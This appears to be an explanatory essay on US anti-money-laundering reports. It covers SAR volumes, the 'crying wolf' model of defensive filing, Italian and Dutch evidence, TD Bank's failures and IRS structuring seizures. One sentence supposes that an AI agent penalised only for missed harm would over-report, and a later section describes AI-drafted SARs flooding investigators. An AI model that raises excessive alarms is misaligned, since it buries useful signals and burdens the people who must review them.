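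### Why the number of SARs is sometimes 4.8 million and sometimes 4.1 million

Of the 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025), banks and credit unions filed 2.8 million and money services businesses filed 1.26 million, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Filers cited structuring in about 1.25 million SARs (roughly a quarter), money laundering in 2 million and fraud in 1.8 million. These categories overlap because FinCEN counts a report under every type of activity that the filer ticks.

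Other publications give a lower total. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* puts it at just over 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8% from 2024. The difference between calendar and fiscal years cannot explain a gap of 700,000, since the two totals were close in 2022. FinCEN received 4,367,197 SARs in calendar 2022, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024), and 4.3 million in fiscal 2022.

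The counts probably differ because the lower one leaves out continuing reports, which are follow-ups on customers a bank has already reported. Butler's article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, *More SARs, not better ones*, says that these reports carry the original's identification number and so never appear as new ones. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020) describes a public tool that counts reports using those identification numbers, which fits Butler's account, but the description doesn't mention continuing reports.

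The numbers are also consistent with this. In 2019 filers sent FinCEN 2,335,559 original reports and 416,135 continuing ones, so originals made up 85% of the total. If the 4.1 million SARs of 2025 are also 85% of that year's total, the total is about 4.8 million. FinCEN's 2020 notice counts both kinds, contrary to Butler's claim that every figure FinCEN has published covers only original reports.

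Continuing reports complicate comparisons between the number of SARs and the number of criminals. Under the 90-day schedule that many banks followed until recently, a customer whose activity stayed suspicious for a year could be the subject of four SARs.

### How investigators use the reports

FinCEN reports that government agencies searched its database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Of these searches, 2.5 million went through FinCEN's own search tool. The other 61.4 million came from federal agencies that have the data built into their own systems, where a single investigation may involve many searches.

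The number of cases is therefore more informative than the number of searches. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) reports that agencies with direct access searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31% from 2014. GAO also surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and more than 72% said they had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. These users most often found the reports helpful for identifying new suspects or expanding an existing investigation. GAO designed the survey to represent all such staff at the six agencies, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less, so it is good evidence that investigators value the reports.

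The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, relies on these reports more than most. It searched the report database in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025. In 89% of the investigations it opened, the main suspect already had at least one report on file. The FBI's figures are lower and vary by type of crime. Reports were linked to 48% of active investigations in its organised drug crime programme, 39% in complex financial crime and 15% in international terrorism.

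In two-thirds of the investigations the IRS opened, the main suspect had a CTR on file. But businesses and banks file more than 21 million CTRs a year, automatically, on anyone who handles enough cash, so many people who run a cash business, honest or not, will have one. The IRS percentages are hard to interpret without a missing figure, which is how many similar taxpayers who were never investigated also had a CTR.

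The detailed figures in IRS (2026) are better evidence for the value of cash reports. Of the suspects with a CTR, 89% had at least one that combined several transactions made on the same day, which is the kind of activity the 1987 rule on adding up transactions was meant to expose. In nearly half of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had a CTR for less than $20,000. If Congress raised the reporting threshold to $30,000, investigators would lose those reports, though some of these suspects will also have made larger deposits.

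Most currency transaction reports (CTRs), however, go unread. GAO found that from 2014 to 2023, agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the CTRs filed in those years. In 2023 alone, they opened less than 3% of the CTRs from the whole period, even counting access through their own systems. The unopened reports may still prove useful, since nobody can tell in advance which customer will become a suspect. But the government's database holds tens of millions of reports on lawful transactions, and investigators may never look at most of them.

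### How many investigations begin with a report

A report can reveal a crime that investigators didn't know about, or it can give them more information about a suspect they already have. Of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began the first way, with a report of some kind.

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards this as proof of failure. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), he says that 11.7% of the IRS's investigations began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR. But according to FinCEN, the 11.7% covers investigations that began with any kind of Bank Secrecy Act report, and of those investigations, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR. So about 10.4% of all the IRS's investigations began with a SAR and about 1.1% with a CTR.

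The title contains the same mistake. The IRS had not yet published its total number of investigations for 2025, so Anthony estimated it at 2,631 from earlier years. On that estimate, about 308 investigations began with a report, 275 of them with a SAR. Anthony then compares the 275 with all 28.7 million reports, three-quarters of which are CTRs. A consistent comparison would be either 275 investigations to 4.8 million SARs, about one in 17,500, or 308 investigations to all 28.7 million reports, about one in 93,000.

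The corrected fraction is still tiny, but it is weak evidence of the reports' quality. The IRS can open only as many investigations as its staff can handle. Even if all 2,631 of those investigations had begun with a SAR, that would be one for every 1,800 SARs. Other agencies also start investigations from the same reports. The 275 includes no FBI investigations, because FinCEN did not publish how many of them began with a report.

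Anthony's broader argument is stronger. About 88% of the IRS's investigations did not begin with a report, yet investigators later used the database in nearly all of them. This suggests that the reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect. Anthony also mentions a former FinCEN director who learned that the FBI valued the data as a source of verified names and addresses, and concludes that the government should have to get a warrant for such information.

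A warrant would not always replace these reports, because an investigator must know which bank to ask for records, and thousands of banks might hold a suspect's accounts. A search of FinCEN's database can reveal accounts and associates unknown to the investigator, as it did after the Loomis Fargo theft. This may be the most useful feature of the reports for investigating a split scheme. Someone who has identified one of the dealer's five helpers could find the others if at least one bank had reported them.

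In each of the country's 94 federal judicial districts, a team of government investigators also meets regularly to look for new cases in SARs and other reports, and assigns promising ones to an agency. The IRS, which leads or takes part in all of these teams, says they seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years. The seizures show that reading reports without starting from a suspect can produce results, but their value is small compared with the billions that banks spend on compliance.

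### Why convictions divided by reports is not a yield

In fiscal 2025 courts convicted 2,795 people whom the FBI had investigated and who were, in FinCEN's words, "tied to BSA Reports". That is about one conviction for every 1,700 of the 4.8 million SARs, or 0.06%, but this ratio doesn't show what share of reports lead to a conviction.

Suppose a bank files a SAR in 2026 on the landscaper who deposited $54,000 in drug money, then files three more over the following year, and a second bank files one in 2027. Nobody acts on the reports until 2030, when an informant names him and an FBI agent finds all five in the database. A court convicts him in 2031. Dividing the convictions of 2031 by the reports of 2031 would compare his conviction with five million reports about other people. A ratio of convictions to reports would also count four of his five reports as failures, even if the agent used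 all five.

Cases often involve many reports. In the FBI's complex financial crime programme, 5,257 people were the subject of 14,167 SARs in fiscal 2025, or nearly three each. Investigators in the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions. Those cases produced 96 convictions, or one for about every 168 reports. Award nominees are not typical cases, but they show that even very productive reports can look wasteful when judged by convictions per report.

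The reports' contribution is also unclear. The informant's evidence might have been enough to convict the landscaper without them. Sometimes the investigation comes first, and a subpoena about a suspect leads the bank to review the account and file a SAR. The FBI's figure would presumably count that suspect too. It also includes people tied only to CTRs, which banks file whether or not they suspect anything.

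Other errors push the ratio down. The 2,795 leaves out convictions in cases the FBI did not investigate, including IRS cases and many state and local police cases, as well as guilty people whom prosecutors chose not to charge. A SAR can also help a bank's regulator or lead the government to seize money without a conviction. Since some errors raise the ratio and others lower it, the figure isn't a reliable upper or lower limit.

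The IRS's 98% conviction rate has a similar weakness. It covers investigations that the IRS recommended for prosecution and in which the main suspect had a report on file. Investigators had already judged these cases strong. Nobody can say how much the reports helped without the conviction rate for equally strong cases that had no report.

To measure the yield properly, FinCEN could follow a random sample of one year's reports for a decade, record who opened each one, and ask investigators what they did differently because of it. A sample of 10,000 would probably be enough to learn something, and it would cost little compared with what banks spend on filing.

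Convictions per report may soon fall because banks are beginning to use AI agents to investigate alerts and write SARs. Butler quotes Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering work, as expecting this to produce more reports "and not necessarily better" ones. If banks file twice as many reports on the same customers and the number of prosecutors stays the same, convictions per report will halve even though no more launderers escape.

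### Satisfaction surveys and missing outcome data

FinCEN's main evidence that the reports are useful is a survey of people who search its database. Of the roughly 1,400 who answered in fiscal 2025, 91% found the data valuable for detecting or deterring crime, and 86% had used it to open a new investigation or examination. These results may be consistent with the IRS's 11.7%, though Anthony sees a contradiction. An investigator who has opened one case from a report and nine from other sources would still count toward the 86%.

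The low response rate is a more serious problem. FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of 2% to 10%, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), and FinCEN did not check whether respondents differed from non-respondents. Suppose 10,000 people use the database and only half of them find it valuable. If 15% of the satisfied users answer the survey but only 1.5% of the dissatisfied ones do, FinCEN receives 750 favourable answers and 75 unfavourable ones. With a response rate of 8%, it would then report that 91% of respondents find the data valuable.

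Real opinion is probably less divided than this, and GAO's more careful survey also found heavy use. But FinCEN's percentages add little to that survey. FinCEN acknowledges in a footnote in its 2025 review that the response rate was below 80% and that it had not analysed the effect of missing answers. It told GAO in January 2026 that it had redesigned the surveys and asked its contractor for such an analysis.

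Nobody has complete figures on outcomes either. The Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies each track their own convictions and forfeitures, and GAO found no comprehensive data for the whole government. It recommended that the Justice Department work with the other agencies on a common method, and the department agreed. The Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, a multi-agency federal programme, began extending its own database for this purpose. The task forces ceased operations in July 2025, and the attorney general formally abolished them that September. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

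The lack of outcome data weakens both sides of the argument. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, the Wolfsberg Group has said there is no evidence that the large increase in reports has given governments more helpful information. That may be right, but without outcome data such evidence would be hard to find even if the extra reports were useful. Defenders of the system can point to many successful cases but cannot say how many would have failed without the reports.

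### Europe and the launderers nobody detects

According to Redhead, Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that only about 10% of the suspicion reports reaching the EU's financial intelligence units were likely to have immediate value for investigators. The units kept most of the others for possible later use. In 2019, former senior law enforcement officials interviewed by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that investigators put just 1% to 2% of reports to immediate use.

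Europol's 10% reflects a judgement about the value of a report when it arrives, while the American banks' 4% is the share of reports that led someone to contact the bank. Both figures suggest that most reports have no immediate effect. Because this holds in both Europe and the United States, under different laws, badly run American banks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

All of these figures start from an alert or a report, so they measure precision. They cannot give the catch rate because they leave out launderers who never set off an alert. The dealer's five helpers, for example, would not appear in any of these totals. A bank could halve its false alarms, and so improve its published results, by ignoring customers like them.

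The closest thing to an overall catch rate is the share of criminal money that governments recover, which the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 at less than 1%. The amount recovered is at least partly on record, but the total is largely guesswork, and the most quoted estimates of global money laundering range from $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Recovering money also takes much more than noticing it, because the authorities have to find it, freeze it and win in court before the owner moves it. Banks may therefore detect much more than 1% of criminal money, but there is no reliable estimate of how much more.

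## Why fines for missed reports produce too many reports

Regulators fine banks for failing to report launderers, but according to Butler, no bank has ever faced serious consequences for filing too many SARs. A bank that is unsure about a customer is therefore safer if it files. The industry calls this defensive filing, and it is partly why banks file so many reports that nobody follows up on them.

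The main result of *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, by the economist Előd Takáts (2006), is that larger fines can produce more reports but, past a certain point, fewer prosecutions. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf appears.

### The bank's choice in the “crying wolf” model

The model follows a single transaction, which is laundering with probability *α*.

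1. The bank pays to monitor the transaction and sees a signal, either high or low. The signal is right with probability *δ*, so laundering produces a high signal *δ* of the time, and a lawful transaction produces a low signal equally often.
2. The bank decides whether to report, which costs it *c*. The government learns only whether the bank filed a report, not which signal it saw.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, and may look harder at transactions with a report.
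4. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*. It never fines the bank for reporting a lawful transaction.

Takáts makes the report this coarse because a short form cannot convey everything that a bank's staff know about a customer. A regulator also cannot reconstruct years later how suspicious the transaction looked. The fine therefore depends on what the customer turned out to be doing, even if the bank had little reason to suspect it.

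After seeing the signal, the bank can work out the probability that the transaction is laundering. It is *β*₁ after a high signal and *β*₀ after a low one:

*β*₁ = *αδ* / (1 − *α* − *δ* + 2*αδ*)

*β*₀ = *α*(1 − *δ*) / (*α* + *δ* − 2*αδ*)

Here *β*₁ is the share of high signals that come from laundering (their precision), and *β*₀ is the share of low signals that do. The signal has a catch rate of *δ* and a false-alarm rate of 1 − *δ*. If 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time (*δ* = 0.9), 100,000 transactions divide as follows.

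| | High signal | Low signal |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 900 | 100 |
| Lawful | 9,900 | 89,100 |
| Share that is laundering | 8.3% | 0.11% |

Even a high signal is usually wrong, but it makes laundering 74 times as likely as a low signal does.

The bank reports when the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the cost of a report. If *d* is the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering, the bank reports when *βdF* > *c*, or *F* > *c* / (*βd*). Suppose *d* is 50% and a report costs $50, which is plausible given FinCEN's estimate at the time that a SAR took between half an hour and three hours to complete. The bank then reports a high signal if the fine is more than 50 / (0.083 × 0.5), or about $1,200, and a low signal if the fine is more than 50 / (0.00112 × 0.5), or about $89,000.

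| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports per 100,000 transactions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1,200 | Nothing | 0 | |
| $1,200 to $89,000 | High signals only | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| Above $89,000 | Everything | 100,000 | 1% |

Holding the discovery chance at 50% simplifies the model. In the full version, the government chooses how hard to investigate each transaction, and its best choice is to investigate in proportion to the probability of laundering. It would then be 74 times as likely to uncover the truth about a reported transaction as about an unreported one, so *d* could not exceed about 1.3%. Both limits on the fine would be at least 37 times higher, but the upper limit would still be 74 times the lower.

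The example also leaves out the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs $5 per transaction, the fine must be at least about $2,300, not $1,200, to make checking the signals worthwhile for the bank. The upper limit stays at $89,000 because the bank has already paid for monitoring when it decides whether to report a low signal.

### Why a report on everyone carries no information

When the bank reports every transaction, the probability that a reported one is laundering is 1%, the same as for a transaction picked at random. Investigators with time for 1,000 cases would expect to find 10 launderers among these reports, compared with 83 if the bank reported only transactions with high signals.

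As the fine increases, prosecutions in the model therefore rise and then fall back to where they started. With the numbers above, a government that chooses how hard to investigate prosecutes laundering about 7.5 times as often when the bank reports only high signals as when it reports everything or nothing. Reporting everything is worse than reporting nothing, because the bank pays for monitoring and reports that help no one.

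The same reasoning applies to real banks, which do not report every customer and have many degrees of suspicion rather than two. A bank should report whenever the probability of laundering is above *c* / (*dF*), which is 0.5% for a fine of $20,000 and 0.05% for a fine of $200,000. As fines grow, the bank reports on weaker suspicions. If a developer penalised an AI agent for missed harm but not for false alarms, the agent would have the same incentive.

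The assumption that reports are coarse is less realistic, because the narrative in a SAR often lets an investigator tell a strong case from a weak one. But someone or something has to read the narrative first, and weak reports take up reading time too.

### Evidence from the United States, Italy and the Netherlands

Takáts's evidence comes from American trends. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were coming to see filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

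FinCEN's complaint is decent evidence of defensive filing, but the trends are weak evidence that fines reduced prosecutions. FinCEN imposed its first fines of this kind three years after prosecutions peaked. A broader measure of fines did rise sixfold between 1996 and 2001, though it includes fines on individuals. Investigators may also have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

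Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, just after it had told banks to rely more on their own judgement and less on fixed criteria. They used yearly provincial data to estimate how much evidence banks required before reporting a customer, and how this related to the number of reports and the amount of laundering. They concluded that banks required less evidence than before and were probably reporting too much.

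This inference is shaky. Nobody can observe a bank's standard, so the researchers estimated it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking. Because the estimate is based partly on the number of reports, it unsurprisingly moved with that number. The article also describes the standard as negatively related to laundering, but its results table shows a positive relationship. The researchers had no data on laundering that banks missed, so they inferred from their own theoretical model that it had fallen.

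The more direct evidence is the share of analysed reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit dismissed. It rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, which fits a crying-wolf account, but fell to 4% by 2011. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the fall to a new computer system at the unit. If new software can change the dismissal rate that much, the rate is a poor measure of how banks behave. The study also doesn't compare banks that faced larger and smaller fines, so it cannot show that fines were the cause.

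A stronger Italian study points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses quarterly data from 2012 and 2013 on 736 banks, of which the authorities inspected 325. It compares the change in each inspected bank's reports, from the quarter before inspection to the quarter after, with the change at similar uninspected banks. This removes the effect of differences between banks that stay constant over time, such as large banks always filing more.

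Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. The intelligence unit rates the risk of every report, and the inspected banks filed about 1.6 more low-rated reports and 1.7 more high-rated ones per quarter. The share of high-rated reports did not clearly change, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large fall unlikely. Almost all of the increase came after inspections that led to disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. These banks seem to have monitored more transactions, or monitored them better, since merely lowering their standard for filing should have reduced the average quality of their reports.

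The authorities did not choose banks at random, so inspected banks may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for. All four researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy, including its intelligence unit, which carried out the inspections. This is still the best of the studies, and it fits the lower part of Takáts's curve, where more pressure on banks brings in more useful reports. Its results don't show what a much larger fine would do.

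*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the United States with the Netherlands, where fines for not reporting were small. Dutch authorities passed 371 cases of non-reporting to prosecutors between 2002 and 2007. Most ended in a fine of €175 to €11,250, and the maximum was €150,000. In 2005 the Netherlands gave banks more discretion over what to report. By 2007 the number of reports, excluding those from money transfer businesses, had halved from 50,631 to 25,093. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports suspicious in 2007. Convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

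In the United States, by contrast, fines were large and the number of SARs from banks and similar institutions roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. Takáts would expect this pattern, but countries can differ in many ways besides their fines. The Netherlands raised one of its automatic reporting thresholds from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005, which would have reduced the number of reports regardless of how banks viewed fines. Money transfer businesses, which Unger and van Waarden exclude, filed 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007, and the total including them was rising. The Dutch unit could also check each report against police, tax and social security records, so some of its success may have come from better analysis.

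The Dutch exception does not seem to have lasted. The Dutch central bank, DNB, has since said that the number of unusual transactions banks report "has risen sharply" and that its legal powers have expanded over the years.

Together, these studies make it likely that pressure from regulators increases reporting. None compares otherwise similar banks that face different fines, so nobody knows whether fines in any of these countries are high enough to do harm.

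### TD Bank and the purpose of fines

Some banks report far too little. In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not automatically monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Executives had ruled that the bank's budget must not grow from year to year, and the bank added no new monitoring rules between 2014 and late 2022.

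Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep the deposits going through. FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to file SARs on thousands of transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The bank had filed more than 500 cash reports on one launderer's transactions without identifying him, so an investigator searching for his name would not have found those reports.

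In the model, a bank stops monitoring when the expected fine is less than the cost of monitoring. TD Bank had some reason to think the fine would be lower. In 2013 FinCEN fined it $37.5 million for failing to report nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions connected to a Ponzi scheme, or about four cents for each unreported dollar. In 2024 the bank faced much larger penalties, $1.3 billion from FinCEN and about $1.89 billion in a criminal fine and forfeiture. FinCEN also made it hire a consultant to search its old transactions for any it should have reported in SARs.

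The criminal fine was based on how long the bank had lacked a working anti-money-laundering programme, not on how many launderers it had missed. The law allows up to $500,000 for each day without such a programme, and prosecutors counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023. They had never before sought the maximum against any bank, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea*.

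A daily fine of this kind has an advantage over the one in Takáts's model, because a bank can avoid it by building a decent monitoring system and gains nothing by reporting every customer. But Takáts points out that regulators tend to judge a system by the suspicious transactions it missed. Banks that expect this will still file reports defensively.

### Smaller fines, fees, grades and feedback

The model's most direct remedy is to reduce the fine until banks report only high signals, but a low fine could increase laundering as well as leave it unreported. Takáts suggests that a government unsure of the right level should err on the low side, since a bank that reports nothing gives investigators as much information as one that reports everything, at less cost. TD Bank is a good reason to doubt this advice. The model assumes that a fixed share of transactions are laundering, but launderers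 look for banks with weak controls, and TD Bank's own employees described it as "convenient" for criminals.

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate harder on its own. If that raised the discovery chance in the example from 50% to 100%, a bank would start reporting everything at a fine of about $45,000 instead of $89,000.

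Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States would accept lower fines, because its legal system relies heavily on severe punishment. Takáts also proposes a promise not to fine banks with good reporting records for some period, which may be easier to pass. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to act mainly against significant or systemic failures has a similar aim.

Another remedy is to charge the bank a fee for each report. A $50 fee would double the cost of reporting in the example, and so double both limits, to about $2,400 and $178,000. A bank that faced a fine of $100,000 would then report only high signals instead of everything. The government could return the fees to banks as a group, so that the industry lost nothing overall. But a bank would pay the same fee for an excellent report as for a useless one, and if the fine were only $2,000, the fee would stop it from reporting even high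 signals. A government would also find it hard to justify charging for tips about drug money.

Banks could give investigators more information if they graded each report by how suspicious the transaction is. A bank that reported all 100,000 transactions but marked the 10,800 with high signals would tell investigators just as much as one that reported only those. But banks need a reason to grade honestly. If regulators fine banks when a transaction graded low risk turns out to be laundering, banks will grade every transaction as high risk.

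Italian banks already grade their reports from 1 to 5, with discouraging results. After an inspection, the share of reports that banks graded as high risk rose by about seven percentage points, while the intelligence unit's ratings showed no clear change. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to look more diligent.

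Feedback to banks seems the most promising remedy because it could make the signal more accurate. If banks learned which of their past reports had helped investigators, and the signal became right 95% of the time instead of 90%, the precision of reports on high signals would nearly double, from 8.3% to 16%. The fine at which a bank starts to report everything would also rise, from $89,000 to about $188,000, so defensive filing would become less attractive even if the actual fine stayed the same.

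Banks hear little about what happens to their reports. For example, special guidance on reports about marijuana businesses has been in force since 2014, but Butler says there is still no clear public account of whether these reports have led to results for law enforcement. Feedback would also come slowly, since an investigation can take years.

### What happens when AI makes reports cheap

Butler expects that AI agents that investigate alerts and write SARs could let a small team handle dozens of cases a week instead of a handful, and that the number of reports could surge over the next two to four years. This forecast relies heavily on the judgement of one practitioner, Jim Richards. But Takáts gave the same warning in 2006, reasoning that any technology that makes filing cheaper weakens the main reason not to file.

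Suppose AI cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $5. The bank then reports high signals if the fine exceeds $120, and everything if it exceeds about $8,900. A bank facing a $20,000 fine, which used to report only high signals, now reports everything. Cutting the cost by 90% has the same effect on its decision as multiplying the fine by ten.

| | $50 per report | $5 per report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100,000 transactions | 10,800 | 100,000 |
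| Launderers reported | 900 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 1% |
| Bank's spending on reports | $540,000 | $500,000 |

The bank files nine times as many reports and still saves $40,000. It also reports the 100 launderers it used to miss, but investigators can't tell them from the 99,000 honest customers.

If reports become cheap enough, no fine will make the bank both monitor transactions and report selectively. When a report costs the bank 50 cents and monitoring costs $5 per transaction, the fine would have to be at least $1,120 for the bank to prefer selective reporting to not monitoring. But once the bank is monitoring, it prefers to report everything at any fine above about $890. The government could solve this with Takáts's fee, by charging the bank $49.50 per report to bring the cost of each one back to $50.

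AI could also help by making the bank's signal more accurate, which software that only drafts reports will not do. When reports cost $5 each, the bank with the $20,000 fine would stop reporting low signals only if AI made its signal right slightly more than 95% of the time, up from 90%.

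## What happens to lawful customers who match a red flag

Investigators never follow up on most suspicious activity reports, and a report that nobody acts on does an honest customer little harm. But some lawful customers who match a red flag lose their money or their bank account. Between 2012 and 2014 the IRS seized the bank balances of hundreds of people, most of them small-business owners, largely because of how they deposited or withdrew cash. Banks also close accounts that produce too many alerts and reports.

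### How structuring lawful money became a crime

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, courts in several parts of the United States did not treat structuring as a crime before 1986, which made it hard to prosecute people who used it to launder drug money. Congress responded with Section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It makes it an offence to structure cash transactions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", whether or not the money came from crime.

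A restaurant owner deposits $8,500 every Monday and Thursday. The deposits are lawful if the owner is banking the takings as they come in, but they are a felony if the owner is splitting up the week's takings so that the bank won't file a CTR, even if the owner has paid tax on every dollar. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten for a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The restaurant's deposits would exceed that threshold, since they total $884,000 a year.

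The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) briefly made it harder to prove the offence of splitting up transactions to avoid reports. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno, Nevada, casino $160,000 after a night of blackjack. When he returned with $100,000 in cash, he learned that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, using a different bank for each check. The government did not claim that he had obtained the cash unlawfully. Ratzlaf admitted avoiding the reports but argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew this was illegal.

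Five of the nine justices agreed with him, because the law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Someone might keep deposits small because they fear the bank's reports would attract burglars, or to hide money from a former spouse. Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the other four that anyone who structures cash knows the government regulates large cash transactions, and is deliberately withholding information the government has a right to.

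The Justice Department had to drop many pending cases because its agents had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. In September 1994, eight months after the ruling, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement. Prosecutors still have to prove that a defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, but ignorance of the structuring law is no longer a defence.

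The government could also take the money through civil forfeiture, a case against the property that does not require convicting or even charging the owner. A judge can approve the seizure on probable cause, and to keep the money the government has to show only that structuring more likely than not occurred. Congress had never required wilfulness for these forfeitures, so a restaurant owner whose account the IRS had emptied could not rely on *Ratzlaf*.

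### What the 2017 audit found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The auditors drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 closed investigations in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, mainly because of structuring. They excluded five that did not belong in the sample and 23 in which they could not determine where the money came from. In 252 of the remaining 278 investigations, or 91%, they found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity beyond structuring and, in some cases, tax violations.

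The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the only known offence was the alleged structuring, and the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, petrol stations and jewellery shops.

The sample left out 204 investigations that were still open. These may have involved more serious crime, since complicated cases take longer to finish. But even if half of them had involved illegal money, about 78% of all the investigations would have involved lawful money.

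TIGTA also read the records of 229 interviews with owners. In 141 of them, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below $10,000. The 91% figure therefore does not mean that 91% of the owners were innocent of structuring. The deposit pattern was a reasonable sign of structuring but a poor sign of any other crime.

| What the IRS might infer from the pattern | Cases that supported it | Share |
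|---|---|---|
| The owner knew about the form and kept transactions small on purpose | 141 of 229 | 62% |
| The owner had broken some other law, including tax law | 47 of 278 | 17% |
| The money came from crime or was part of another illegal activity, apart from the 21 tax cases | 26 of 278 | 9% |

Even the 62% is not an exact measure of guilt, because an owner can deliberately keep deposits small for a lawful reason. Some owners said that their insurance policies limited how much cash they could handle at once. A shop with such a policy would match the red flag, and a copy of the policy would confirm the owner's explanation. In 54 of the 229 cases, the owner gave an explanation that the auditors thought reasonable, but in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. Some owners may also have evaded taxes without being caught, since 39 said they wanted to hide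 their transactions from the government and the IRS rarely followed up with a tax audit.

These mistakes were likely because agents usually seized the money before speaking to the owner. They showed a judge a list of transactions, obtained a warrant and emptied the account. Of the 229 interviews, 210 took place after the seizure. The auditors examined the evidence for 235 seizures and found that only six drew on an earlier interview with the owner. In 68 of the 235, the list included some transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. The IRS told the auditors that it often seized first so that owners could not move the money. That concern is reasonable with a drug dealer, but most of these owners ran established businesses.

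According to TIGTA, the Justice Department also encouraged "quick hits", in which investigators seized money soon after spotting a pattern and then negotiated a settlement. Cases that involve drug trafficking or money laundering take much longer. State and local police who helped could ask for up to 80% of what the government kept, and they received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases between fiscal 2012 and 2015. This gave police a financial reason to look for large, poorly explained bank balances, though the auditors did not show that the money influenced which cases police chose.

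In most cases the owner filed a claim contesting the forfeiture, but only one owner in the sample took the case to a court judgment. She won because the government missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 cases, the settlement negotiations included a promise not to prosecute. The results depended heavily on bargaining. A car dealership that denied structuring lost all of the roughly $262,000 the government seized. A gun dealer got back $450,000 of the $500,000 seized, although according to the evidence the dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit.

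### How the IRS stopped seizing lawful money

The IRS responded that it had followed the law, which does not require seized money to come from crime, and that local prosecutors had directed most of the cases. Both points are correct, but according to the IRS's own manual, the purpose of its seizures was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and few of these owners ran one.

On October 17, 2014, the IRS said it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. IRS officials told the auditors that they wanted to protect the agency's reputation and use its resources more strategically. The *New York Times* published a critical article about the seizures that month. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015.

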